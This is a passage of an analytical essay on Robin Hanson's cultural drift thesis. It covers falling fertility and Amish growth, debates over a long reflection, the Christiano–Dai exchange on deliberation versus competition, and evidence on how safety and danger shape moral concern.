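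This supports Hanson's contrast between 1700 and today, but it also suggests that tolerance for new morals may be hard to separate from tolerance for new machines. Hanson partly concedes this in *Beware Moral Fashion* (2024), where he notes that Europe had a lively taste for fashion from about 1400, well before it had much innovation, and that this taste may have led to the innovation.

### Why technology escapes

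Technology and business practice face the same peace and world market, yet Hanson thinks they are improving at record rates. One reason is that individuals can vary them. A firm can try a new machine without asking anyone, and its rivals can copy the machine if it works. Moral and legal norms are things "we all have to do together", so anyone who departs from them faces disapproval or punishment. Hanson mentions organ donation, evidently meaning paid donation, which he says only Iran permits, so almost nobody can find out how well it might work.

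Couples choose how many children to have, but much of what determines that choice is shared. A couple cannot decide alone how much attention a good parent must give each child, or at what age their friends will think them ready to start.

Hanson compares such norms to the features that define a biological species. All members must share these features to breed with one another, so the features evolve mainly when whole species succeed or fail. A large species is good at improving features that can vary among its members, but many small species are better at improving the features that all members share. He argues that improving the shared features matters more, because more of today's life descends from species in fragmented habitats such as reefs, rivers and rainforests. He adds that industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones.

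When his interviewer asked how large the biological effect was, Hanson called it substantial but said he would have to check the papers. The interviewer pointed out that finance departments in different companies may have more in common with one another than with the engineers in their own companies. Hanson agreed that each behavior has its own scale. His thesis is therefore that the behavior very large populations require of one another is failing, not culture as a whole.

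The other reason is that people agree on how to judge technology. Fishers copy whoever catches more fish. Accountants everywhere define profit as revenue minus cost, and engineers mostly agree about what makes a good screw, so neither profit nor screws go in and out of fashion. Sock patterns do, because nobody can prove that one is worse than another. Hanson argues that people gain status by joining a new trend early but don't like to admit that this is why they joined, so fashion flourishes where a trend could pass for an improvement. Morals are especially prone to fashion because people disagree about how much weight each moral consideration deserves.

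### Wandering off and going back

*Our Big Oops* argues that shared norms can become maladaptive in two ways. They can drift unpredictably from a starting point that happened to work. They can also slip back toward human tendencies that cultural selection had restrained, such as laziness, selfishness and living for the present.

Hanson suggests that farming societies turned foragers into people who worked hard, obeyed, fought and had many children. As the pressure to live this way eases, their descendants may be returning to forager habits. The signs he cites include the spread of democracy, more free time, looser sexual habits, and declines in warfare, hard work, piety and family size.

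These two routes lead to very different long-run results. A return to human nature stops once people reach it, so ten thousand years of safety would do little more damage than the first several hundred. Many people would also, on reflection, endorse parts of where they end up, such as democracy and peace. In a random walk, however, the expected distance from the starting point keeps growing.

When Hanson writes about moral fashion, he tends to describe drift as a random walk. The essayist Paul Graham had described moral fashions as arbitrary distortions that people in each period mistake for goodness. Hanson reads him as saying that moral fashions, like clothing fashions, vary within a limited range, so people could correct the worst distortions of their own time by averaging over other times. Hanson thinks this would fail. Comfort and cost restrain clothing, but he sees no obvious limit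 on morals, and each generation starts from wherever the last one stopped.

A reader replied that moral change seems to him to move roughly toward utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Hanson's loose sense of "drift" already allowed for a steady tendency like this. The reader's point still matters because we would expect a steady direction if people were gradually following an argument, though we would also expect one if they were returning to older tendencies or competing to seem kind.

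Hanson (2024) writes in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason", which leaves open that reason plays a part. He limits the claim to "unconditional" choices, meaning those that are not responses to circumstances. *Beware Moral Fashion* allows that people may have evolved to adjust their values to population density, mortality or disease. Hanson judges that fashion accounts for most of the change today, but he does not measure its share.

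### From value drift to feedback

Hanson developed the thesis over several years. *My Culture Posts*, a list he compiled in early 2025, starts with two posts from 2018, "On Value Drift" and "Spaceship Earth Explores Culture Space". The next, "What If Culture Is Unstable?", dates from October 2023, and more than fifty others followed within sixteen months.

Hanson returned to the subject through his work on fertility. He had noticed that in standard models of economic growth, innovation stops if population keeps falling. When he looked for the causes of falling birth rates, he found about half a dozen cultural trends that all lowered them, and he began to suspect a fault in the process that produces such trends.

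Quillette published Hanson's essay "Beware Cultural Drift", subtitled "Thoughts on Modernity's Monoculture Mistake", in April 2024. Days later he discussed it on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, in *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), where the topics included weak selection, the convergence of elites, and falling fertility as a symptom. *Our Big Oops* combined these into one account with explicit conditions in February 2025.

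Hanson has never been happy with the name "cultural drift". He proposed "maladaptive culture" in May 2024, and he told an interviewer that "cultural drift" was tentative because he was still looking for a description that would make people engage with the problem.

In the fall of 2026, Hanson was posting about cultural drift every few days. On October 4, in "Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift", he considered organizing his message around a few slogans. The title of a post from the previous week, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift", would serve as one. That post opens by describing the ancient world's respect for tradition and wariness of most change.

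Feedback can take forms other than the death of cultures. A fisher whose net comes up empty gets feedback without starving, and a society might get it from a trial, a measurement or an argument. On October 15, Hanson wrote in "Directed Culture Trials" that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". On this version of the thesis, a safe civilization could in principle correct its norms if it found a substitute for death and fragmentation.

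In "Mistaking Context for Virtue", from October 8, Hanson begins by asking readers to imagine a large group of elites from 1700 who receive today's technology, wealth and economic options and also learn new facts. If these elites soon came to think much as people do now, modern people would have little reason to feel morally superior to them. The title suggests that people take credit for values that their circumstances gave them.

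The experiment also counts against the idea that values change in a random walk. If anyone would adopt certain values under modern conditions, those values are a response to something, and people who change their values because they learned new facts may have good reasons.

### Can the Amish inherit the earth?

Falling fertility is Hanson's main example because the harm to the lineage is easy to define. If couples have fewer than about two surviving children on average, and nobody joins from outside, the culture shrinks. He expects world population to peak and then decline, and the economy to decline with it. Small religious groups with large families would then take over. He names the Amish, a Christian group in North America that limits its use of modern technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. He thinks Christians took over the Roman Empire in the same way, by doubling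 in number every twenty years for three centuries.

Hanson's arithmetic is right if the Amish keep growing at the same rate. He puts them at 400,000 people and says they have been doubling every twenty years for over a century. To reach ten billion, they would have to multiply by 25,000, which takes about 14.6 doublings, or roughly 290 years.

They could dominate sooner if everyone else declined. If the other eight billion or so people averaged 1.5 surviving children per couple from now on, with 25 years to a generation, the two populations would be equal in about 215 years, at nearly 700 million each.

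The result is very sensitive to how many children each Amish couple raises who survive, remain Amish and have families of their own.

| Such children per couple | Years to double | Years from 400,000 to 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 20 | 290 |
| 4 | 25 | 365 |
| 3 | 43 | 620 |
| 2.5 | 78 | 1,130 |
| 2 | never | never |

For Hanson's date to be right, the first row has to hold for nearly twelve generations. Parents must keep wanting large families, and child mortality must stay low even as the society that supplies the medicine declines. If couples raise six children, about four in five must stay in the group, and growth stops if two thirds leave.

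Continued growth would also change how the Amish live. Their population would reach ten million after about 93 years and a hundred million after about 160. They could no longer live as a small minority that trades with a much larger society and depends on it for defense. They would need enough land or new kinds of work, and the majority would have to keep tolerating them. Christianity is an imperfect precedent because it grew by converting adults as well as by raising children.

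Readers of *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* raised some of these doubts. One expected a growing Amish population to rediscover liberal values and its liberal branches to become the majority. The same reader thought birth rates elsewhere would recover, because people like having children and are only postponing them for the sake of status.

Hanson's interviewer made the related objection that modern culture might survive by drawing in the children of larger families. European cities lasted for centuries in a similar way. They were once population sinks, but people kept arriving from the countryside.

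Hanson replied that this works only while the large culture exists to attract them. The fertile groups are too small at first to make up for the large culture's losses, and once that culture is gone, people who leave the Amish will have no rich, innovative civilization to join. He added that the Amish have always lost members to the surrounding society, and that they do without cars partly to limit contact with outsiders.

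The same question came up in 2026, when Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, interviewed each other about culture. In *Hanson-Caplan*, Caplan introduces the conversation as combining Hanson's interest in cultural drift with his own interest in the subject of his latest book, *You Have No Right to Your Culture*.

One listener was surprised that Caplan and Hanson, who both advocate larger families, took so long to bring up fertility. Caplan seemed to the listener to assume that the culture of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies is winning because it is better. The listener thought this was incompatible with Hanson's prediction that insular religious cultures will replace it.

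Both views can be true for a while. A culture whose couples average 1.5 children can maintain its size if it gains one convert for every three children of its own. It can keep winning in Caplan's sense as long as enough outsiders are willing to join. Hanson's forecast is about what happens once most of the remaining outsiders are unwilling.

### Is low fertility a case of drift?

Even if the projection is right, it doesn't show that drift caused the decline in births. Hanson was struck that about half a dozen cultural trends all reduce fertility. If there were six and each had an even chance of raising or lowering it, the probability that all six would lower it would be 1 in 64, so independent random walks are a poor explanation. But Hanson found these trends by looking for causes of low fertility, which would exclude trends that encourage larger families, so some of the agreement comes from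 how he chose them.

The rest could have a common cause, perhaps a return to forager habits, as Hanson suggests. Chan (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, proposes that very low fertility results from a mismatch between evolved human needs and modern surroundings. Large populations, fragmented communities, inequality and constant displays of exaggerated status heighten both real and perceived competition, and some people respond by pursuing status obsessively or withdrawing.

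Chan's article is a conceptual review and does not test this explanation against Hanson's. Chan's explanation, unlike Hanson's, implies that people might have more children once the pressures eased, without anyone first changing the norms. Both explanations could be partly true, since competition for status would encourage a norm of intensive parenting.

### Competition for the wrong prizes

Hanson claims that selection has weakened, but he accepts that competition remains intense. Companies, politicians and entertainers compete for attention all day, and most ideas fail to win people over. This competition now rewards something other than survival. People still copy the world's elites, he writes, but the markers by which they recognize someone as elite also appear to be drifting.

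Tan's *The sterile society* (2026) gives a more general account of how this can happen. Competing systems pursue proxies, which are simple indicators that stand in for complicated goals. The systems that score best on these proxies spread, and they gradually lose the variety they need to adapt in the long run. Tan calls the modern form "hyperselection" and applies the idea to popular culture, academia and urban design. For example, an academic field might choose papers by citation counts until its members mostly write the kind of paper that others cite.

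Tan's article presents a perspective and does not measure the loss of variety, but it explains why fierce competition among ideas would not answer Hanson's argument. It also makes his phrase "weak selection" misleading, because on Tan's account modern selection is unusually strong but favors the wrong thing. A long reflection could have this problem even without markets or elections, if its participants competed to be seen as profound.

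### Fewer people, fewer ideas?

Hanson's forecast of decline depends on a link between population and innovation. He assumes that the rate of innovation depends on how large current economic activity is relative to all past activity. Recent activity is always a large part of the total in a growing economy, but it becomes negligible in a shrinking one. If effort fell by 1 percent a year, all future effort would add up to only a hundred years of work at today's level.

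Boyd and Richerson, whose theory of culture Hanson builds on, are less worried than he is. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by his interviewer, quotes their answers to a question about falling fertility. Boyd said that science and engineering now have specialized institutions and depend less on population size than informal innovation in a village did. He cited a model by Alex Mesoudi in which complicated skills take longer to learn and extra people bring diminishing returns. Boyd would worry about a population of 100,000 but thinks ten billion is a lot of people. Richerson added that formal education exposes each person to far more technical knowledge than village life could.

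Hanson replied that Boyd was mistaken, "probably from not knowing relevant economics literatures". The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, is more cautious and writes that his results "are not a forecast". The interviewer adds that innovation has been very uneven across history, and that Britain had a relatively small population when the steam engine first became profitable there.

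Hanson is right that ideas come from people, but his model leaves out how much more productive some institutions are than others. The essay attributes to him the view that innovation will end in 50 to 100 years. His model supports that date less well than it supports a warning that population decline would slow innovation.

He allows that innovation could still continue if AI as capable as humans became cheap enough in time for machines to replace the missing people. He doubts this will happen soon enough, though his interviewer considers that doubt quite pessimistic given recent progress. Even if it did happen, Hanson doesn't expect AI to fix cultural drift. AIs would take their values from human culture, and if people required them to keep sharing that culture, their values would decline along with people's.

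### Whose problem is it?

Someone who heard Hanson speak at the Manifest conference in 2024 was puzzled by his alarm, because if the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection between cultures is working as it should. Hanson had urged his audience to look at culture "from the outside", but he feared the loss of liberal values, technology and innovation, which is a loss only to people who already value them.

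Hanson replied that this was the idea. People value parts of their culture that would disappear if a very different one replaced it, so they have reason to prevent that, just as Romans who loved Rome had reason to prevent its fall. The outside view is meant to help them see the threat. Because the present culture is so global, he thinks its collapse would probably do widespread damage, though he doesn't consider human extinction the main risk. He most wants to save open intellectual inquiry, which he doesn't think the Amish or the Haredim value.

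This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what the argument establishes. The theory of selection predicts which cultures will last but gives no reason to want them to. Hanson's reason comes from values he holds as a member of the culture he calls maladaptive, and by his own theory those values may themselves be products of drift. His interviewer noticed a circularity, since people want to protect parts of their culture from natural selection, and Hanson says this protection is what went wrong.

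Hanson could avoid this circularity by relying on his point that a lineage must survive to achieve anything else, which treats adaptiveness only as a means. The worry about drift would then not require adaptive values to be correct, a stronger claim that he defends separately.

### Fear of stasis and fear of drift

Hanson seems to have had the opposite fear when he attacked the long reflection on Overcoming Bias on October 20, 2021, warning of a world that changes too little. He argued that if ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group that had grown fond of it could veto the end, and the pause might last forever. *My Culture Posts* does not include this post among his writings on culture.

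The two fears have a common source. A worldwide authority strong enough to stop irreversible change would also leave few independent cultures and little competition between them. If such a world settled on a bad norm, such as one favoring endless discussion, there would be no rival culture doing better without it. Hanson's 2021 point that small choices add up also makes drift more serious, since people might be unable to restore a norm once it had drifted.

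They fit less well on the subject of change itself. Hanson admires 1700 partly because change was slow. A pause that froze technology and customs would improve two of his four conditions, since neither the environment nor the culture would change much. Culture might then drift less than it does now. His preferred remedy for drift would also have a government steer people's culture, so his objection cannot be to intrusion alone.

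In Hanson's theory, the most dangerous combination would be a freeze on material life while values could still change. People would spend their time revising their morals but could learn almost nothing about the results from their circumstances. Ord's version is milder because it lets most progress continue.

People would also keep having children. Premise 4, that selection between cultures would be weak, may hold for a century but perhaps not for ten thousand years, which is about thirty-four periods of 290 years. Unless the authorities controlled family size or broke up insular communities, groups with many children and little interest in the debate could come to outnumber the people conducting it.

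## Whether good reasoning itself depends on competition

During a long pause, the people debating might also get worse at it. People copy their habits of reasoning from others, just as they copy their views on family size. They learn whom to trust, what counts as evidence, and whether to change their minds after losing an argument. Philosophers call these epistemic norms. If these norms decay, a civilization loses its means of noticing its other mistakes. Premise 7 allowed for this possibility, since rivalry between cultures might have kept people's reasoning sound.

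Wei Dai raised this worry in a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano proposed a way to protect deliberation without stopping competition. By deliberation he means working out what we want, learning about the world, settling disagreements and finding better methods for all of this. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He thinks competition distorts deliberation because it pushes people to change themselves in whatever way helps them win. For example, a party that needs votes will tend to adopt the ideology that spreads best, even if its members wouldn't believe it after thinking it over.

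Competition can also settle a disagreement before anyone has worked out the right answer. Suppose one country believes that everyone has a duty to have four children and another believes that large families are wrong. While neither knows which will end up stronger, both have reason to promise the other fair treatment. If their economies grow quickly and negotiations are slow, one country may become far more powerful before they agree, and it will then have much less reason to make the promise.

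Pausing competition would avoid this, but Christiano thinks a pause would be hard to achieve, since it would have to halt any economic development that might give one side an advantage later. He would rather "decouple" competition from reasoning about values, so that rivals keep competing but the results don't affect their conclusions. People can do this only to a limited extent today, because years of competing change them. Christiano thinks trustworthy AI systems could make it much easier by earning money and providing defense while their owners thought. The owners would later decide what to do with the proceeds.

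Talking to people who disagree is one of the best ways to test a view, but it also gives each side a chance to mislead the other. Christiano suggests that groups could agree to avoid some kinds of manipulation, or could deliberate separately for a long time, although they would then learn little from each other. He expects the result to be messy.

Christiano also sees a danger in complete separation. If people's resources no longer depend on how well they think, a community with badly flawed epistemic norms can keep its share forever and spend it on projects that nobody really likes. Under competition, it would lose ground to communities with more accurate views. He finds it "a bit scary" to imagine a world where the only remedy is to wait for such people to correct their own thinking. He still favors separation on balance, with some safer forms of rivalry left in place, such as states competing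 to be good places to live.

### Fashions in reasoning

Dai thinks the danger is greater than Christiano allows. He suggests that today's epistemic norms came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in living standards. Perhaps very few people know how to deliberate well without such pressure. If so, a society could quickly lose the norms once it no longer felt that pressure, and nobody knows how to prevent this.

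Dai borrows a comparison from Hanson's *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?* to explain how the norms might decay. Clothes keep people warm, but they also display wealth and allegiance, and display matters more in a mild climate. Beliefs likewise have both a practical and a social role. An engineer who is wrong about a bridge will suffer for the mistake, so engineers mostly want accurate beliefs about bridges. Someone who is wrong about a national election or an abstract philosophical question suffers almost no consequences, but friends and colleagues notice the opinion. Hanson expects the social role to dominate on such subjects. In a protected reflection period, mistakes would have very few practical consequences, and most of the questions would be abstract.

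Dai applies the comparison to beliefs about how to reason. Quoting statistics, quoting scripture and telling a personal story can each show that a speaker belongs to a respectable group. If people choose among them for that purpose, standards of argument will change much as hemlines do. Dai supposes that certain groups found effective norms by luck and that competition then spread them. Without competition, it is unclear what would counteract later chance changes. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt norms of reasoning, as Dai thinks cable news and social media have done.

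The historical part of this argument is better evidence of how the norms spread than of whether they are good for ethics. Conquest tests a whole society at once. European powers won with ships, guns and money, which habits of careful inquiry helped produce, but the conquerors' religion and racial theories spread too. Some of the pressure Dai describes was also peaceful. A country can copy its neighbor's schools to become as rich, without fearing invasion, so a safe civilization could keep this kind of pressure as long as some of its communities visibly did better than others.

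Signaling can evidently support good reasoning when the audience rewards it with status. Dai has described belonging to an online community whose members gain status by pointing out where others haven't been careful or skeptical enough. He is very grateful for it, though he admits that it must look as absurd from outside as any other status game. Hanson makes a similar point about academic journals and other institutions, which can arrange social rewards so that people gain by being right. But a safe civilization would need audiences that keep demanding good reasoning, and the drift Dai fears would affect them too.

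Dai also asks what would happen if people let machines do all their competing. Much of what people think and say is ultimately meant to show intelligence or loyalty, which helps them win jobs, allies and mates. If they no longer needed to impress anyone, they might reason more honestly, or they might lose interest in reasoning.

### How much could be lost

Christiano replied that he and Dai differ mainly in degree. Views range from a rosy one, in which a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out, to a pessimistic one, in which nearly everyone goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible. He saw little evidence that societies commonly backslide permanently. He also found little support for the idea that communist China recovered only because its policies had failed to solve basic material problems, and that a richer country might have stayed stuck. He noted that insecure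 property and threats of violence play an essential part in many cases of severe backsliding, and that people in the world he proposes would face neither.

Dai answered that direct evidence of permanent decline is hard to get because nobody can see the far future, but that he was seeing a severe decline in the present. In local policy discussions, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him were sure that the American presidential election had been stolen, and he could not change their minds. These cases suggest that reasoning can get worse within a few years. But they come from a country with many competing parties, companies and news channels, so they fit Christiano's view that competition distorts deliberation at least as well as they fit Dai's.

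The two also guessed how much of the future's potential value people will lose by failing to deliberate correctly.

| Guess | What it assumes | Share that competition could save |
|---|---|---|
| Dai: easily more than 50% | Many people never give up their bad ideas, or have AI systems lock them in | Not stated |
| Christiano: 10% from avoidable failures | The wisest people alive could avoid these, and the main risk is that someone locks in a poor view | Perhaps half |
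| Christiano: a further 10% from hard failures | Even the wisest people alive could not reliably avoid these | Little |

Christiano and Dai both assume there is a best outcome against which to measure losses. If people reflecting carefully would arrive at different ideals, the size of the loss depends on whose ideal is used. Christiano's figures also imply competition is worth about five percentage points, before subtracting the harm it does to deliberation, which he doesn't estimate. Dai's figure for the loss is much larger, but it doesn't show that competition is worth more. If people lose half of all potential value and competition could prevent a tenth of that loss, competition is again worth five points.

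A temporary lapse in reasoning could do permanent harm if people are able to lock in their values during it. In another discussion, Dai worried that something like China's Cultural Revolution could break out during a long reflection. The person he was talking to expected such an episode to pass and longer-term trends to resume. Dai feared that a movement in power for only a few years might abandon the reflection and make its values irreversible.

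The length of the pause then matters a great deal. Suppose each century carries a 0.1 percent chance that a temporary movement locks in values that waste everything. Over ten thousand years, the total chance is about 10 percent, but it rises to 63 percent if the chance per century is 1 percent. A tenfold disagreement about a small risk would therefore be enough to produce the gap between Christiano's figure for avoidable failures and Dai's guess, although neither reached his number this way. Over a thirty-year generation, even the higher rate gives only about 0.3 percent. Christiano told another commenter that he had been picturing ten years or more of deliberation, perhaps up to a generation, so his optimism may not extend to a pause of ten thousand years.

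### Thinking without growth

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), an EA Forum essay by a writer called Larks, extends the worry from rivalry to material progress in general. Larks argues that contact with reality trains people to think. Hunters who deceive themselves about their prey go hungry, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. Larks gives two answers to the objection that skill at hunting or trade gives no insight into right and wrong. The first is that some moral truths may depend on facts, such as what happens when people are free to make their own choices. The second, which is more important, is that practical work rewards people who can follow a chain of logic and accept new arguments, and philosophers can use the same habits. Larks adds that engineering raises the status of logical thinking even if engineers never do philosophy.

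This is plausible, but Larks doesn't show that the habits carry over. Dai had trusted one person with a great deal of his money, yet could not talk that person out of the stolen-election theory. The same person later feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine. One acquaintance proves little, but the case illustrates how people can be sensible about matters they handle every day and careless about everything else.

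Larks also expects politics to get worse if growth stops. In a growing economy, most people can become richer without anyone becoming poorer. When total wealth is fixed, people put more effort into claiming a larger share, and moral arguments help them do this. A group that wants more land will look for a theory that justifies giving it more. This contest selects for moral propaganda, because groups start with the conclusion and then look for reasons to support it.

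The essay overstates how zero-sum a society without growth has to be. A baker and a shoemaker both gain when they trade bread for shoes, even if the town produces no more of either than last year. Larks concedes that the long reflection might not forbid growth. Since Ord's version would let most progress continue, the essay's objection applies mainly to a stricter pause.

Some ideas spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, or encourage believers to shame anyone who disagrees. Larks fears that in a world without war or expansion, these attractions would outweigh deliberate choice. MacAskill would discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in power. Larks thinks this is not enough, because a researcher can mislead everyone without lying, by rerunning an analysis until it gives the acceptable answer. Larks also doubts that letting people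 move between societies would replace the test that competition provides.

As evidence, Larks says that "woke" ideas, which the essay regards as largely unconcerned with truth, have taken a firmer hold in universities than in private businesses, even though universities exist to pursue truth. The essay's explanation is that a business has to make a profit, so most employers care far more about what their staff produce than about what they believe, while an academic's career depends on the opinion of other academics, who lose little by being unfair to someone they disagree with.

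The comparison is weak evidence. Larks does not measure how common these ideas are in either place or show that they are false, and universities also differ from businesses in the age, politics and interests of the people they attract. Universities also have competition. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* describes a marketplace in which academics are rewarded for output and each would like to produce a hundred times as much and crush the others. This is the misdirected competition that Tan describes, since producing more research does not necessarily make it more accurate. A business's profit also depends on the accuracy of only some of its beliefs. A tobacco company has to be right about what smokers will pay, but it can be wrong about whether it should sell cigarettes and still do very well. The comparison does make it plausible that peer opinion has more influence where success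 is hard to measure.

The essay's other example is Japan, whose rulers tightly restricted foreign trade and travel from the 1630s to the 1850s. Larks says that, as far as the writer knows, Japan did not use its isolation to produce any great advance. But the country did produce some notable ones. Seki Takakazu worked out a form of determinants, a basic tool of algebra, in 1683, and Hanaoka Seishū performed surgery under general anesthesia in 1804, four decades before surgeons in Boston made it famous. Still, Japan fell behind in weapons and industry, and American warships forced it open. This supports the idea that a society without rivals may not act on its weaknesses.

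But Japan was not a test of the long reflection, because its rulers were trying to keep order, not to organize an inquiry into ethics. Its later history is also evidence against permanent decline. After more than two centuries with little war or foreign competition, the Japanese adopted modern science and industry within a few decades. However, they could learn from foreigners who had continued to advance, while a worldwide civilization in a protected reflection period would have no outsiders to learn from.

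### What corrects mathematicians

Pure mathematics is evidence that good reasoning does not always need the threat of failure. A false theorem about abstract surfaces does not leave anyone hungry or bankrupt, yet mathematicians agree on far more than philosophers do. David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set out for mathematics in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. By the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

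Chalmers's explanation is that a proof uses only premises and steps that everyone in the field accepts. A mathematician who dislikes the conclusion has to accept it or find a faulty step.

Mathematicians don't always look for the faulty step, though. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) recalls that from 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied and used one of his papers without noticing that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. He discovered the mistake only in 1999 or 2000, when Pierre Deligne took notes at his lectures and checked every step. Voevodsky found a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications and published the corrected argument in 2006. He concluded that people hardly ever check a difficult argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. This is prestige bias among experts who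 have an excellent method for finding errors. Voevodsky went on to develop foundations that would let computers check proofs, because a computer's check doesn't depend on the author's reputation.

A whole school of mathematicians can also let its standards slip, which is closer to what Dai fears. In the first half of the twentieth century, Italian geometers came to rely on intuitive arguments with gaps. In 1946, according to Wikipedia's *Italian school of algebraic geometry*, Francesco Severi claimed to prove that a certain kind of surface can have at most 52 nodes (points where the surface pinches together). Mathematicians now know of one with 65. Severi would not accept that his arguments were inadequate, and bitter disputes followed. By then mathematicians elsewhere had begun to doubt the school's reasoning, and André Weil and Oscar Zariski rebuilt the subject on firmer foundations.

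The Italian school was corrected without war or bankruptcy because its claims were precise enough for a single example to refute them, and because mathematicians outside the school did not share its habits and could gain status by doing better. Competition for status therefore helped, as did the existence of other schools, which a worldwide monoculture might lack. If everyone belonged to Severi's school, a surface with 65 nodes would still contradict him, but people might take much longer to look for one.

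Larks could reply that the discipline of mathematics comes from the society around it. Governments pay for mathematics departments partly because engineers and armies need people who can calculate, and many students learn rigor while training for practical jobs. The success of mathematics shows that a field can correct itself without direct pressure to survive, but not that a whole civilization could do so for ten thousand years.

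Ethics has only part of what makes this possible. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers reports, 26 percent favored deontology, which bases ethics on duties, 24 percent favored consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, 18 percent favored virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 32 percent gave other answers. Chalmers argues that philosophers can usually reject a premise without giving up much. Suppose someone argues that adding happy people makes the world better, and that couples should therefore have four children. An opponent who finds the conclusion absurd can deny the premise. The debate then produces more sophisticated versions of both views without forcing either side to concede.

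Philosophers agree on many smaller results, often about which views fail or imply others. For example, they might all come to accept that a duty to have four children follows from one set of premises and contradicts another. Over ten thousand years, such results could rule out many confused positions. People would still be free to choose among the remaining positions, and their choice could follow fashion.

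Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics because no fixed number of rounds of debate may be enough to settle every question. He compares philosophy to a machine that can keep revising its answer. The machine may eventually settle on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether the latest answer is final. Similarly, a civilization might reach correct values in its third millennium and be persuaded to abandon them in its fourth.

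In later comments on the EA Forum, Dai adds that people who have read the same arguments often disagree strongly about which are better, and that philosophy lacks the quick, easy feedback available in some other fields. He thinks a solution would require a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy works, convincing enough for everyone to accept it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson is more hopeful, because he thinks philosophy is already a science, though not a natural one. If he is right, philosophers may need better practice more than a new method. Judging by the survey, ethics seems to have a long way to go by either route before arguments correct moral errors as reliably as proofs correct mathematical ones.

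### Values formed without emergencies

People who reasoned perfectly might still form different values in a safe world, because they would have different experiences. Lukas Gloor makes this point in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, where he imagines someone reflecting in an ideal retreat while the outside world is paused. He suggests that many people who devote their lives to a moral cause do so out of a kind of desperation at the state of the world. The retreat has no poverty or factory farms, so a person there is less likely to build an identity around ending them. Working out one's values might instead feel like writing a novel one has always wanted to write.

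Gloor, commenting on Larks's essay, applies this to the long reflection, in which humanity would have solved or suspended its most serious problems. He considers the effect neither good nor bad in itself. Comfortable people may see more clearly because they aren't frightened or exhausted, but they may also give too little weight to suffering they have never seen. After ten thousand years of safety, nobody would have met anyone who had lived through a famine, yet they would be deciding how much misery a larger population could be worth.

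Gloor is also unsure what happens to values when people have no need to compete. They might reflect more carefully, or they might adopt extreme values that they could never have motivated themselves to live by in ordinary life. He offers no evidence about which is more likely, but he argues that a person could reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they met the arguments and the people around them as they reflected. If so, there may be no single set of values that a person would endorse after ideal reflection. Two civilizations, one living in safety and the other facing emergencies, could reason equally well and still reject each other's values.

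## The case that security lets values improve

People who fear hunger, infection or attack tend to care less about outsiders and to be less willing to question their own side. If so, the struggle for survival has held back moral thought, and a civilization that ended it would free people to ask who deserves concern and why. Supporters of this view can add that the change has already begun. As the richer countries became safer over the past three centuries, they abolished slavery, gave women the vote and passed laws against cruelty to animals.

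### How danger narrows concern

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer the most developed theory of this kind in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue against "evoconservatives", who hold that moral concern cannot widen much further because evolution made people tribal. Their reply begins with water fleas, some species of which grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators in the water where they develop. Armor slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea in safe water does better without it. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic, because the same genes produce different results in different surroundings.

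Buchanan and Powell propose that exclusive morality, which reserves full moral concern for one's own group, develops in response to signs that once went with danger from outsiders, such as disease, violence and competition for scarce resources. The more of these signs people detect while growing up, the more exclusive their morality tends to become. When the signs fade, concern can widen.

Evolution might have produced this flexibility because outsiders were useful as well as dangerous. Early human groups traded over long distances, married into one another and formed alliances in war. A band would have lost these benefits if it attacked every stranger, but it might not have survived if it trusted them all. This history is uncertain, but Buchanan and Powell's case against the evoconservatives depends only on the flexibility existing, whether or not natural selection favored it.

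Unlike fleas, people also learn about danger from one another. A child can learn to fear a tribe without ever meeting a member of it. This is safer than learning by trial and error, but it means a false alarm can have the same effect as a true one.

Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill compared countries and found that ethnocentric and authoritarian attitudes are more common where infectious disease is more common. Buchanan and Powell also report that racist behavior increases in severe recessions, that distrust of outsiders grows in war zones, and that outbreaks such as Ebola lead people far from any infection to favor harsh policies toward foreigners.

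Experiments provide other evidence. Joseph Henrich and his coauthors had people in many societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner. The partner decides beforehand which offers to refuse, and if the partner refuses, both players get nothing. People from societies with more developed markets made fairer offers.

This evidence better supports the claim that threats narrow concern than the claim that lasting safety widens it. Countries with a lot of disease are usually also poorer and worse governed, so the effect of disease is hard to isolate. Henrich's players had partners from their own communities, so their offers measured fairness toward an unknown neighbor, not toward a foreigner. Markets may make people fairer, but fair-minded people may also find it easier to build markets.

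Norms can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Buchanan and Powell mention the culture of honor in the American South, which some researchers trace to settlers from lawless herding regions, where a man had to answer theft with violence. The norm changed slowly even after police and courts made it unnecessary.

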